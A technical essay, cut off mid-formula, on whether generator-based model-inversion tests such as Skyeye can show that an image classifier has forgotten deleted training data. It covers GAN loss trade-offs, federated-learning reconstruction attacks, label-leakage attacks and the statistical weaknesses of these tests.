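# Using generative models to test whether a trained network has forgotten deleted training data

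## What it means for a network to forget, and what the generator test claims

Machine unlearning means altering a trained neural network so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its training data. The data may have to be removed because a person has withdrawn them, or because they turned out to be mislabelled, out of date or planted by an attacker. Researchers have proposed many ways to check whether the alteration worked. One family of checks uses an image generator, a second network that turns random numbers into artificial pictures. The tester uses the altered network to steer the generator and looks at the resulting pictures. If they resemble the data that should have been forgotten, the tester concludes that the network has not forgotten that data.

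### Why deleting the files is not enough

A neural network is in effect a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples in small batches, measures the error in its answers and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Once training ends, the network uses only the weights, not the examples. Deleting the examples from a company's servers therefore doesn't change the network. In their survey of the field, *Machine Unlearning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call such a deletion "relatively meaningless" by itself.

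An engineer cannot remove one example's contribution from a network the way they would delete a known row from a database. Each weight combines small shifts from thousands of examples, and Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that there is no clean way to locate a single example among the weights, let alone delete it.

The problem is urgent partly for legal reasons. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, entitles people, on certain grounds, to have their personal data erased without undue delay. Whether that right applies to a trained network is still disputed. The European Data Protection Board (2024) holds that a model trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous, so regulators must judge case by case.

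### Three versions of one network

Take a network that reads handwritten digits. MNIST, a standard collection for this purpose, has 60,000 training images in ten classes, one for each digit. Suppose the network's provider must make it forget the digit 3. The 3s, roughly 6,000 images, are the deleted data, and the images of the other nine digits are the retained data. Three networks now matter:

- the original model, which learned from all ten digits;
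- the unlearned model, which the provider gets by altering the original, and which the tester examines;
- the retrained model, a fresh network that learned from the nine retained digits alone.

Let A be the training procedure, D the full training data and F the deleted data. The original model is A(D) and the retrained model is A(D without F). An unlearning method M takes the original model and the deleted data and returns the unlearned model M(A(D), F), which should be indistinguishable from A(D without F).

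The retrained model is the standard because the 3s never affected its weights. In *Forgetting to Witness*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) removed one class from an MNIST classifier by retraining. Accuracy on that class fell from 99.74% to zero, while accuracy on the others stayed near 98%.

A retrained model with zero accuracy on the deleted 3s still has to give some answer when shown one, and that answer depends on what it learned from the remaining data. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, retrained a network on MNIST without the 8s and found that about three quarters of the 8s passed for 3s, judging by the network's score for "3". In a network trained without cars, about 90% of the cars passed for trucks. A network retrained without 3s presumably also makes some mistakes more often than others. Wang and colleagues propose an unlearning method that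 aims for random guesses on the deleted data, but a model that guesses at random does not behave like a retrained one.

If retraining is the standard, a provider could simply retrain, but this can take too much computation. A small digit classifier retrains quickly, but a provider with a large network and a steady stream of requests would have to start again each time. Exact unlearning tries to get the same result with less computation. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) call a method exact when its unlearned models follow the same probability distribution as retrained ones. They compare distributions because training involves chance, such as random starting weights, so even two retrained models will not be identical. One well-known scheme, SISA, splits the training data into portions, trains a separate network on each and combines their answers. After a deletion,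 the provider retrains only the networks whose portions held the deleted data. The provider must have set up training this way from the start, and if every portion holds a mixture of digits, a request to delete all the 3s means retraining every network, which removes the saving.

Approximate unlearning changes the original model's weights with little computation. One method trains the network a little further on 3s with wrong labels. Another adjusts the weights to increase the network's error on the 3s. A few approximate methods provably guarantee that, for any set of possible networks, the probabilities that unlearning and retraining produce a network in that set differ by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε = 0.1. But the proofs usually rest on assumptions that deep networks do not meet, and *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) classes most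 unlearning methods for deep networks as heuristic, meaning that they carry no guarantee. Heuristic methods most need testing. A data owner may also want to test a provider's claim of exact unlearning, since a provider can save money or keep valuable data by only pretending to comply.

### Forgetting a class and forgetting a record

Removing every 3 is class deletion, which takes a whole label out of use. Most people who invoke a right to erasure want record deletion, which removes only their own data. Suppose one of the writers whose digits are in the collection withdraws her fifty 3s, while thousands of 3s by other people stay. A model retrained without her images still recognises 3s, very probably including most of hers, because they look like everyone else's. High accuracy on the deleted data is therefore close to uninformative after record deletion, whereas after class deletion it is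 strong evidence that the model has not forgotten.

The same applies to pictures. If the network was supposed to forget every 3, a generator that draws a convincing 3 under the unlearned model's guidance would be some evidence that it had not. If only the fifty images had to be forgotten, the network can still retain the general look of a 3, and the tester would need a picture that shows the peculiarities of that one writer's handwriting. Xue and colleagues point out that, in general, a reconstruction check that recovers the look of a class cannot verify that single records were forgotten.

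### Classifiers, generators and discriminators

The digit reader is a classifier. It takes in the brightness of an image's 784 pixels and passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the last one. The final layer gives one score for each of the ten labels. A label's output probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all ten scores. If an image scores 5 for "3", 3 for "8" and 0 for each of the other digits, the classifier gives "3" a probability of about 84% and "8" about 11%, and the other eight labels share the rest.

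Hidden features are the numbers in the layers between pixels and scores. Nobody chooses their meaning in advance, but after training, images of the same class tend to have similar features and so cluster together. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues plotted the features of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Cars and trucks formed well-separated clusters in the original model, but these clusters had merged in the model retrained without cars.

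A network's outputs can change while its hidden features stay the same, which matters for any test of forgetting. If a provider deleted a classifier's output for "3", the classifier would never answer "3" again, but its hidden layers would be unchanged. Bhattacharjee and colleagues included this trick among 14 methods for making a small MNIST network forget the 3s. Almost all of the methods, including this one, reduced accuracy on 3s to 0.6% or less, but no heuristic method matched the retrained models on every measurement of the hidden features. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) likewise reports that some approximate methods move the boundaries between labels but leave much of the deleted class's structure in place.

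A generator works in the opposite direction from a classifier. It takes a list of random numbers, often with a requested label, and returns an image, which is just noise before training. In the classic design, a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator trains alternately with a second network called the discriminator. The discriminator receives both real and generated images and learns to distinguish them, while the generator adjusts its weights so that the discriminator rates its images as real. If training goes well, the generator produces plausible images without ever receiving a real one, because it learns about real images indirectly through the discriminator.

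To test for forgetting, the tester adds the unlearned classifier to this arrangement and keeps its weights fixed. The tester requests a 3, the generator draws an image, and the classifier assigns a probability that the image is a 3. The tester then trains the generator to raise that probability. Wang and colleagues built their test, Skyeye, along these lines. A tester can also leave a pretrained generator unchanged and search for random inputs that make it produce images the unlearned classifier labels "3". Both methods are forms of model inversion, which recovers inputs that a classifier assigns to a chosen label to learn what its training data looked like.

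### What the tester can see

Xue and colleagues distinguish three parties: the data owner who asks for the deletion, the model provider who carries it out and the auditor who checks it. One person may have two of these roles, as when the data owner is also the auditor. The checks an auditor can do depend on what they have access to.

A tester with access only to outputs sends images to the classifier and reads the probabilities, or perhaps just the winning label. If she has the weights, she can also read the hidden features and calculate how each pixel should change to make "3" more probable, which is the information a generator needs to train efficiently. Users in Wang and colleagues' scheme have the weights because they download the unlearned model and run the test on their own machines. *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025) describes an earlier inversion test by Chundawat and colleagues in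 which the attacker also had the unlearned model's weights, but no earlier version of the network.

Deleted records are much easier to identify with access to the model from before the deletion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deleted records exactly from small classifiers, then tried to identify which ones they had deleted. They did no better than chance using the new model alone, but when they compared it with the old model they scored 0.953 for batches of 250 deletions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The deletion was exact, so the new model had forgotten everything that retraining would forget, and it was the difference between the two models that revealed the deleted records. A tester who has both models must therefore ensure that a reconstruction comes from the unlearned model alone, to avoid attributing to it information that only the old model held.

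### The inference, and its reverse

Suppose the test succeeds and the generator, under the guidance of the unlearned classifier, draws 3s. The argument from there to a failure of unlearning has three premises:

1. A generator guided by the network can express what the network knows.
2. Guided by this network, it produced something like the deleted data.
3. Nothing else could have supplied that content.

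So the network retains information about the deleted data.

Wang and colleagues assert the first premise when they say the generator learns from the classifier's knowledge and then visualises it. The second requires judging resemblance, which is easy for a digit and much harder for one face among many similar faces. The claim that nothing else could have supplied the content looks most open to challenge. The discriminator may have seen real 3s, or a ready-made generator may have learned them from other data. The shape may also come from the retained digits, since an 8 with its left side open is nearly a 3.

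Bogen and colleagues describe such a case with the image generator CommonCanvas. Its developers kept unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse out of the training data, where the character appeared only in personal photographs. The model could still draw Mickey Mouse when asked. A classifier is a different sort of network, but there too, content that resembles removed data need not come from that data. Running the same test on a retrained model is the natural way to find out how often this happens.

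If the generator draws the other nine digits well but produces a smudge instead of a 3, that does not by itself show that the network has forgotten the 3s, though some published tests treat it as if it does. Wang and colleagues judge unlearning ineffective if the generated content closely resembles the deleted data, and successful otherwise. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) likewise states that inversion should fail if the network has forgotten a class, and should recover the features of the class if it has not.

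Wang and colleagues state that their test assumes a generator should no longer be able to produce good images of a class the model has forgotten. Under this assumption, a good image shows that the model has not forgotten the class. Inferring forgetting from a bad image requires the converse assumption, that the generator will produce a good image whenever the network retains the class. This depends on the power of the generator and of the search, and it can be false even if the first assumption is true. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* gives a reason to doubt it, because its inverted images were not visually recognisable even when they came from the original model, which had not forgotten the class.

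Each inference therefore needs its own evidence. To trust a success, a tester has to know how the test behaves on networks that never saw the deleted data. To trust a failure, the tester also has to run the test on networks that are known to retain the data, including some that retain it only in their hidden features.

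## Training a generator against the unlearned classifier

Wang and colleagues designed Skyeye for federated learning, in which many people train one shared network without pooling their data. Each participant's device trains a copy on local data and sends the new weights to a central server, which merges the copies and sends the result back. When a participant asks for a deletion, the server runs an unlearning method and she downloads the altered classifier, with only the operator's assurance that the deletion worked.

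To check this herself with Skyeye, she trains a generator and a discriminator from scratch, using the downloaded classifier as a fixed guide, and then generates images for each label. If the 3 is unclear but the other nine digits are clear, she concludes that the classifier has forgotten the 3s.

### An attack that became a test

The idea comes from an attack on federated learning. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) showed in *Deep Models Under the GAN* that a dishonest participant can find out what other participants' data look like. In their example, the victim holds 3s and 1s, while the attacker holds only 1s and wants to see the 3s. In each round of training, the attacker downloads the current shared network and uses a copy as the discriminator to train a generator, which learns to make pictures that the copy classifies as 3s. The attacker then labels these fake 3s as a made-up class,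 trains a local network on them and uploads the new weights. The victim's device now has to learn to tell real 3s from fake ones, which adds more detail about real 3s to the shared network and makes it a better discriminator in the next round.

On MNIST, the generator began to draw good digits once the shared network reached about 80% accuracy. Hitaj and colleagues also attacked a network trained on the AT&T collection, which has ten small greyscale photographs of each of 40 people. In one run, forty honest participants each held one person's photographs and the attacker held no data, yet the attacker's generator reconstructed a victim's face. In other runs, the participants added random noise to the weights they shared to protect their privacy. When they added so much noise that the network stopped learning, the generator failed too. This failure is the paper's most encouraging result for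 a test of forgetting, because it suggests that the generator's pictures depend on what the classifier has learned about a class. If so, removing that knowledge should make the pictures worse.

However, Hitaj and colleagues state that the attack works only while the shared network is still training, a condition that a test of forgetting cannot meet. If the generator finds a meaningless pattern that the network labels "3", the attacker gives it his made-up label, and the next round of training teaches the network to reject it. An unlearned classifier gets no such correction because the provider has finished training it, so a generator can keep exploiting the same weakness throughout its own training. Hitaj and colleagues saw the difference when they trained an image classifier on the full MNIST training set and then searched for inputs that the finished network would assign to each label.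 They got no clear digits, but a GAN whose discriminator trained alongside the generator did produce them.

Wang and colleagues could not train a generator against the downloaded classifier alone, so they used two networks for the two jobs that one network did in Hitaj and colleagues' attack. The frozen classifier scores whether a generated image fits the label, and a new discriminator scores whether it looks real. They otherwise follow Hitaj and colleagues in how they build the generator and discriminator, and they test on the same two datasets. The new discriminator has to be trained on real images. The attacker needed none of his own because the victim's device kept supplying real 3s to the shared network.

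### How Skyeye trains its networks

For MNIST, Skyeye's generator takes 100 random numbers and one of the ten labels. It arranges them into a stack of grids, 7 cells by 7, enlarges these to 14 by 14 and then to 28 by 28, and returns a greyscale image. Let D be the discriminator's probability that the image is real, and C the unlearned classifier's probability for the requested label. Training reduces the generator's loss,

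L_G = −μ_d ln D − μ_c ln C,

where μ_d and μ_c are weights that Wang and colleagues both set to 0.5. The term −ln p is zero when the probability p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0, so a picture needs a fair score from both networks to have a low loss. The discriminator has a loss of its own,

L_D = −μ_f ln(1 − D(generated image)) − μ_r ln D(real image),

which is low when the discriminator gives generated images a low probability and real images a high one.

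The program goes through the real images in batches, 100 digits or 40 faces at a time. For each batch it does two things:

1. The generator makes images from fresh random numbers and randomly chosen labels. The program computes L_D on these and on the real batch, and adjusts the discriminator's weights to reduce it.
2. The generator makes new images, and the other two networks return D and C. The program computes L_G, works backwards through both networks to find how each pixel should change, and adjusts the generator's weights accordingly. It repeats this several times before moving to the next batch.

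After training, the generator produces images for every label. The published decision rule returns 1 if the images for the deleted label are of poor quality and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues do not define "poor". A person judges the images by eye, although numerical measures of resemblance exist.

The generator uses the same weights for all ten labels, so the nine retained digits partly check whether its training worked. If they also come out badly, the GAN has failed and the smudge under "3" is not evidence of forgetting. Clear retained digits show that this generator can draw digits, but not that it could have drawn a 3.

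The requested label appears in the generator's loss only through the classifier C, and the discriminator never receives it. In the standard conditional GAN, as *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes it, both the generator and the discriminator receive the label. Such a discriminator learns from labelled real images what a 3 looks like and can teach the generator to draw one without a classifier. The generator could then draw a 3 even if the classifier had forgotten the digit. Skyeye's discriminator checks only whether an image resembles the real ones in general and would accept a realistic 7 when a 3 was requested, so the generator can learn which shape goes with the label "3" only from the classifier.

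The closest method to Skyeye in the image-generation literature is the auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), introduced in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (Odena, Olah and Shlens, 2016). Like Skyeye, an AC-GAN rewards its generator both for realism and for matching the requested label. But an AC-GAN trains its classifier together with the generator, on real and generated images, while Skyeye uses a frozen classifier that may or may not have forgotten a class. Because the two generators have the same goals, several results about AC-GANs still help explain what Skyeye's generator does.

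### What it costs to draw a 3

The table uses invented numbers to show how the two terms of the loss compete when the tester requests a 3. In the first two rows, the provider has retrained the classifier from scratch without 3s, so it gives almost no realistic digit a noticeable probability of being a "3". In the last row, the provider has used a method that takes less compute, and the classifier still gives real 3s a 0.3 probability of being a "3".

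| Picture drawn for the request "3" | D | C | Loss with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Loss with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic digit, retrained classifier | 0.5 | 0.001 | 3.80 | 1.31 |
| Unrealistic image, retrained classifier | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2.30 | 2.86 |
| Realistic 3, classifier that still recognises 3s | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

D = 0.5 is the natural value for a realistic picture. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), the paper that introduced GANs, proves that the best possible discriminator returns exactly 0.5 for every image when generated and real images follow the same distribution, because it then cannot tell them apart.

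With equal weights, a realistic digit has a loss of 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 6.91 = 3.80 under the retrained classifier. An unrealistic image, such as a tangle of strokes that raises the score for "3", has a loss of 2.30. Training therefore moves the generator towards the tangle, and the tester sees the picture degrade. Under the classifier that still recognises 3s, a proper 3 has a loss of only 0.95, lower than either alternative, so the generator learns to draw it. Skyeye is supposed to use this difference to distinguish a network that has forgotten from one that has not, and it works with these numbers.

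The test stops working if the tester puts too much weight on realism. On these numbers, the generator switches from the tangle to a realistic digit when that weight passes about 0.70. With 0.9 on realism and 0.1 on the label, for example, the realistic digit has a loss of 1.31 and the tangle 2.86, so the generator draws a realistic digit even though the retrained classifier is the same. Which digit it draws depends on which realistic shape the classifier rates as closest to a "3". If the discriminator's real images include 3s, it could well be a 3. This would be a false alarm, because the reconstruction would look like evidence of retained data although the network retains none.

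The same trade-off occurs in ordinary AC-GAN training. In *Improved Input Reprogramming for GAN Conditioning*, Dinh, Seo and colleagues (2022) point out that an AC-GAN's generator can improve its label score by giving up image quality. For a simple artificial dataset with overlapping classes, they prove that training can get stuck at a worse solution at some settings of the label weight, even with a perfect discriminator. An engineer who wants good images tunes the weights until this problem goes away. A Skyeye tester, however, measures the loss of quality, so the choice of weights partly determines the result. Wang and colleagues report results only for equal weights and for runs that drop one term entirely.

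With equal weights, the loss is −0.5 ln(D × C), so training pushes the generator toward pictures with the largest product of the two probabilities. The tangle in the table has a product of 0.01, and a realistic 3 with D = 0.5 has a larger one as soon as C exceeds 0.02. A classifier that gave every real 3 a probability of 0.03 for its proper label would practically never answer "3" and would score zero on the usual accuracy check, yet the generator could still learn to draw the digit. If real classifiers behave like this, equal weights have the advantage that Skyeye could detect traces that accuracy misses. But Skyeye could also falsely report traces in a retrained classifier that gives 3s a probability of 0.03 by accident, and only measurements on many retrained networks would show how often that happens.

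Even when the generator draws the deleted digit, it tends to draw a clear, typical example. Hou, Cao and colleagues (2021) explained why in *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier*. They assume an AC-GAN whose classifier has learned the true label probabilities of the real data. The average of −ln C over the generated images then splits into two parts. One measures how far the requested labels depart from those that real data would give to the same images. The other is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label Y that remains after seeing the image X. Training reduces both, and the easiest way to reduce the entropy is to avoid every shape that could pass for two different digits. The generator therefore learns to leave out 3s that could pass for 5s or 8s, even though people write them. According to *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* (2019), AC-GANs lose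 variety on real datasets even when the label term has a small weight.

The label term pushes the generator toward typical examples of a class. This does little harm when testing class deletion, since the tester only needs to see a typical 3, but it is a serious handicap for record deletion, which requires seeing the unusual details of individual records. Wang and colleagues therefore present Skyeye as a test of class deletion and check record deletion by other means.

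### Digits and faces

Wang and colleagues first trained classifiers on every class, using a small network for the ten MNIST digits and a similar one for the AT&T faces, with nine training photographs of each of the 40 people. Guided by these classifiers, the generator produced recognisable pictures for the requested labels in both collections. Skyeye can therefore reveal a class that the classifier fully retains, at least on easy data, which the inversion in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* could not do.

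They then removed one class at a time by retraining from scratch. For each of the digits 0 to 4 and for six faces, they show a real example, a picture generated before the deletion and one generated after it. They report that the generator succeeded for every class except the deleted one.

These are the two easiest cases for a test of forgetting, because one set of classifiers knew the deleted class as well as any other and the other set had never seen it. In practice, the uncertain cases lie between them, where a provider has altered the original model with little computation and nobody knows how much of the deleted data it retains. Wang and colleagues had such classifiers, since half of their paper compares approximate unlearning methods. After one of these methods, the MNIST classifier still recognised 29.16% of the images of the deleted digit. It recognised 0.09% after another method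 and none after their own. They show no Skyeye pictures for any of the three.

A classifier that recognises 29.16% of the images of a deleted digit probably resembles the last row of the table above, although accuracy and average probability are different quantities, so the generator should draw the digit clearly. Confirming this would have been a useful but modest first step, because anybody with a few real examples of the digit can discover a 29% recognition rate in seconds without training a generator. Skyeye would be worth using on the classifiers that scored 0.09% and zero if it could show whether they still encode the shape of a digit they no longer recognise, but it is not known whether it can.

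The paper gives no error rates either. Wang and colleagues show five deleted digits and six deleted faces. Even if these were eleven independent trials and nobody selected the best-looking ones, seeing no false alarms would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 24%. A participant would want a much lower rate before accusing a provider of ignoring her deletion request. GAN training is also known to be unstable, so the same classifier could yield a clear digit in one run and a poor one in the next, and the paper does not report how much the pictures varied between runs.

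The choice of data also makes the method look better than it is. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) raised this objection to the original attack by Hitaj and colleagues in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*. They argue that GAN pictures resemble the training data only when all members of a class look alike, as 9s roughly do, or photographs of one person. When they ran a GAN attack on a classifier that sorts faces by gender, the pictures for the label "female" showed a generic woman's face, which did not reveal whether any particular woman's photograph had been in the training data. They add that there is no evidence that these GANs can distinguish a training image from any other member of the same class. Skyeye was tested only on the two collections for which the objection has the least force. Wang and colleagues report accuracy for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose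 classes contain much more varied photographs, but show no generated pictures for them.

The AT&T faces have one merit as a test case: each label stands for one person, so deleting a class deletes everything the network learned from that person's photographs, which is what someone invoking a right to erasure would ask for. This depends on the network's task. If the same photographs had been used to train a gender classifier, deleting one woman's pictures would leave the label "female" in use, and a generic woman's face would be the correct output both before and after the deletion.

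*Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* (2018) describes a later attack that gets closer to individuals. Its discriminator must also identify which participant a sample came from, and in experiments on MNIST and AT&T, the attack recovers samples belonging to one chosen participant. But the attacker is the server, which receives weights from every participant during training, whereas a user who downloads one finished classifier has no comparable information.

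### What happens without the discriminator or the classifier

Wang and colleagues also trained the generator with each of its two loss terms alone. The classifier's term ties each digit to the requested label, so without it one would expect plausible digits that don't reliably match their labels. Only the discriminator's term pushes the images to look like handwriting. From the resulting images, Wang and colleagues conclude that the generator cannot properly express what the classifier has learned without the discriminator.

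*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) explains why. The paper describes a search for images that classifiers trained on MNIST or on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would label with high confidence. The search found images that were unrecognisable to people, yet the networks assigned them to a class with 99.99% confidence. A classifier learns to separate its training images and learns very little about the enormous number of other images that 784 pixels can form. If the classifier's term is the only one in the loss, such an image gives a loss close to zero, and nothing pushes the generator towards a real digit instead.

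A generator trained without a discriminator can still pick up information from a classifier. *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* (2019) trained a generator against a frozen MNIST classifier, using no real images. A second network then learned from the generated images and the classifier's outputs on them, and reached 98.20% accuracy on real digits, against 98.91% for the original classifier. The generator's loss had further terms, including one that kept the classes balanced, and some of the information must have come from the classifier's outputs rather than the images. Even so, images that mean nothing to a person can evidently carry much of what a classifier has learned.

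This weakens Skyeye's decision rule, which treats a poor picture as a sign of forgetting. The discriminator makes what the classifier has learned visible to a human judge. If it fails, the picture may be poor even though the classifier has not forgotten the deleted class. The rule therefore depends on the discriminator working for that class in particular, which depends on the real images it was trained on.

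### Which real images the discriminator saw

The published algorithm lists a "real dataset D" among its inputs. Elsewhere in the paper, D stands for the combined data of all users, including the deleted part, while the retained data have their own symbol. If D has the same meaning in the algorithm, the discriminator trained on real examples of the deleted digit. But Wang and colleagues also have each user run the test locally, and a single user does not hold everyone's data. They aim to find out whether users with only part of the data can evaluate the forgetting of their own, but they report no experiment that settles this question.

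The answer changes what the pictures mean. Take some image x, and let p be its probability density among the real images that the discriminator trains on and q its density among the generated ones. If the two terms of the discriminator's loss have equal weight, x contributes −p ln D − q ln(1 − D), which is smallest at

D = p / (p + q).

Hou and colleagues use the same formula for the optimal discriminator. If a tenth of the real images are 3s and a tenth of the generator's images are equally good 3s, D is 0.5 for those 3s. If the real images contain no 3s, p is zero for every 3, so D is also zero, however good the generator's 3s are.

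Suppose the tester, to be thorough, has removed the 3s from the discriminator's training data. A real discriminator is imperfect, so let it give a well-drawn 3 a probability of 0.005 instead of the ideal zero. Let the classifier be the one that still recognises 3s, with C = 0.3. With equal weights, the generator's loss is 3.25 for the 3 and 2.30 for a tangle with the scores in the table. The generator therefore learns the tangle, and the tester declares the 3s forgotten although the classifier still recognises them. This is a missed residue, meaning that information about the deleted data remains in the network but the test does not find it. A discriminator that has never seen a 3 can make almost any classifier look as if it had forgotten the 3s. The numbers in this example are invented too, and a real discriminator might give a 3 a higher probability because it shares most of its strokes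 with other digits.

If the discriminator was trained on real 3s, the generator can learn the shape of a 3 from it, and the classifier only has to distinguish that shape from the nine other digits. A clear 3 then shows that the classifier can still tell 3s from other digits, but not that the generator learned the shape from the classifier. The tester could have found this out by running the classifier on the same real 3s and reading its output probabilities.

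The generator may even draw deleted digits under the wrong label. If it draws no 3s at all, q is close to zero for them and the discriminator's D for a 3 rises towards 1. This rewards the generator for drawing 3s when asked for another digit, as long as the classifier accepts them as that digit. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that retrained classifiers can make such errors, accepting 8s as 3s. A network retrained without 3s could likewise accept some of them as 5s or 8s, and the generator could then draw 3s when the tester requests one of those digits. A tester should not treat these 3s as evidence against the provider, since the discriminator's own training images would be enough to explain them.

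Wang and colleagues' main result is the contrast between pictures made before and after retraining, and its strength also depends on which real images the discriminator trained on. If it trained on the same images both times, only the classifier differed, and the contrast is good evidence that the classifier decides whether the deleted digit appears. If they dropped the deleted class from the real images for the second set of pictures, the digit might have disappeared even with the original classifier. Their notation suggests that they used the full data throughout, but they do not say so. A single run with the original classifier and the reduced data would have shown whether the change in data alone could make the digit disappear.

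A participant testing at home would naturally use her own photographs as the real images, since she usually still has them. In the AT&T experiment, that would mean nine training photographs of one face. A discriminator can nearly memorize so few images, and a generator trained against it will come close to reproducing them. She would then see her own face and might blame the provider, even though the image came from the photographs she supplied. One warning sign would be the same face appearing when she requests other people's labels. She could avoid the problem by using a generator pretrained on faces, but then she would need to know whose faces it was trained on.

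## Searching a generator for images the unlearned classifier recognises

A participant who has a generator pretrained on other people's faces can search its inputs without changing the generator, so she does not need to train anything on her own photographs. This kind of search developed from a simpler one in which the tester adjusts an image's pixels directly, without a generator.

### Adjusting the pixels

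Let x be an image, y the deleted label and P(y | x) the probability that the unlearned classifier gives to y. The tester starts from a blank image or random noise and repeats the step

x ← x − α ∂[−ln P(y | x)]/∂x.

The derivative measures how quickly the loss −ln P(y | x) rises as each pixel gets brighter. Each step moves the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss, and the step size α sets how far they move. For an MNIST digit, each step changes all 784 pixels slightly, and after enough steps the classifier usually gives the label 3 a probability close to 1.

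Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) used this search as an early check on unlearning in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly deep image classifier, on MNIST and tried to remove the 3s in three ways. The first was to continue training the model on the other nine digits. The second was to train it on 3s with random wrong labels. The third, amnesiac unlearning, was to record during training how much each batch changed the weights, then later subtract the changes from every batch that contained a 3.

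After the classifier had trained for ten more passes on the nine retained digits, the search still produced somewhat recognisable 3s. When the classifier was trained on wrong labels instead, the search almost immediately stopped producing useful images. After amnesiac unlearning, the search produced dark, jumbled images that still hinted at the shape of a 3, but that shape had nearly disappeared after five to ten passes of further training. The search therefore distinguished a weak unlearning method from a stronger one in this experiment.

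The evidence is weak, though. Graves and colleagues ran several searches on each network and kept the images that looked most like a 3. They judged the images by eye because they found no acceptable measure of recognisability. They also had no model retrained from scratch to compare with. Their "naive retraining" starts from the original model's weights, so it is a mild form of unlearning. They warn that such attacks don't measure how much information a network has retained.

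Chundawat and colleagues later added the missing comparison. According to *How Secure is Forgetting?*, they ran a pixel search on the original model, a retrained model and their unlearned model. The search produced images that revealed the class when run on the original model, but random patterns when run on the other two. The result on the original model shows that the search could find the class when the network had learned it.

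That is far from guaranteed. For example, the search that Hitaj and colleagues ran on a finished MNIST classifier failed. Graves and colleagues credit their success to starting from slight noise, running a fixed number of steps and cleaning up the image only once every 500 to 1,000 steps. Such small changes in procedure may determine whether a fully retained digit appears at all.

### Reading the confidence when the picture is noise

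Weidong Zheng and colleagues, in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, found that a search can be useful even when its images are unrecognisable. They inverted LeNet, a small network for MNIST and similar greyscale images, and ResNet-18, for colour images, and got images that looked like near-random noise. The original model's confidence was as high on its noise images as on real examples of the class, but a retrained model's confidence was much lower on the noise image for the deleted class than on those for the other classes.

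The white-box version assumes the attacker has the weights. The attacker starts from several random images per label and updates them with the rule above, adding penalties for extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The attacker then keeps the best image for each label, records the classifier's highest probability for it, and treats labels with unusually low probabilities as deleted.

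The black-box version needs only the output probabilities, not derivatives, but its search is much less efficient. It starts with a population of random images and uses P(y | x) as each image's fitness. It makes a new image by joining the first part of one fit image to the rest of another and randomly changing a pixel. The fittest images pass unchanged into the next generation.

Zheng and colleagues tested both versions on four datasets of ten classes each, after retraining and after four approximate unlearning methods. Their success rate is the share of classes that the attack correctly identifies as deleted or retained. The table gives averages for the version that compares each label's confidence with a threshold.

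| Classes deleted | White-box | Black-box | Answering "retained" for every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten | 98.45% | 77.75% | 90% |
| Three of ten | 91.22% | 75.89% | 70% |

The last column, which is simple arithmetic, makes the black-box results much less impressive. Zheng and colleagues compare their rates with a guessing baseline of 50%, but when only one of ten classes is deleted, an attacker who always answers "retained" is right 90% of the time. At 77.75%, the black-box attack makes more than two mistakes per ten classes, so even if it always caught the deleted class, it would on average mislabel about two retained classes as deleted. The white-box attack does succeed, with about one mistake in 65 classes.

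An outsider can use the search to work out which class the provider deleted, even when the deletion was perfect. For models retrained without one class, the white-box success rate was 99.75% with the threshold and 100% with a second criterion based on entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the labels. The likely reason is that a digit classifier retrained without "3" still has an output for "3", which every training image pushed down because "3" was never the right answer. The search therefore finds no input that raises that output very far. If each label stands for a person, the outsider learns whose data was deleted, although the network holds nothing about that person's face.

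The retrained MNIST model still recognised 28.30% of the images of the deleted digit, whereas Wang and colleagues' retrained classifier recognised none, so the retraining may not have been clean. On the other three datasets the figure was 0.15% or less, and the entropy criterion's perfect average covers all four datasets.

The drop in confidence has a more basic weakness as a test of forgetting, because it shows only that the network has mostly stopped using the label, which happens after both thorough and superficial deletion. The white-box attack also scored 100% on networks that the provider had merely trained further on the retained data, although these still recognised 8.60% of the images of the deleted digit on MNIST and 11.93% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

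The scoring also assumes that something was deleted. The entropy criterion sorts the ten labels into two groups and always declares the less confident group deleted, even if the network is the original model. The threshold is the average confidence minus a multiple of the standard deviation, so it changes with the number of deleted classes. Suppose retained labels have a confidence of 1.0, deleted ones have 0.3, and the multiple is 1. With four classes deleted, the threshold is 0.38, and all four fall below it. With five deleted, the threshold drops to 0.30, and none fall below it. Zheng and colleagues report that white-box success on retrained SVHN models drops steeply once more than four classes are deleted, which is consistent with this arithmetic, though they don't give the multiple they used.

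### Moving the search inside a generator

A pixel search can end anywhere among all possible images, and most of them are noise. A search through a generator can only end at images the generator can draw. Let G be the generator and w the list of numbers it turns into an image. The tester looks for the w that minimises

−ln P(y | G(w)) + λ R(w),

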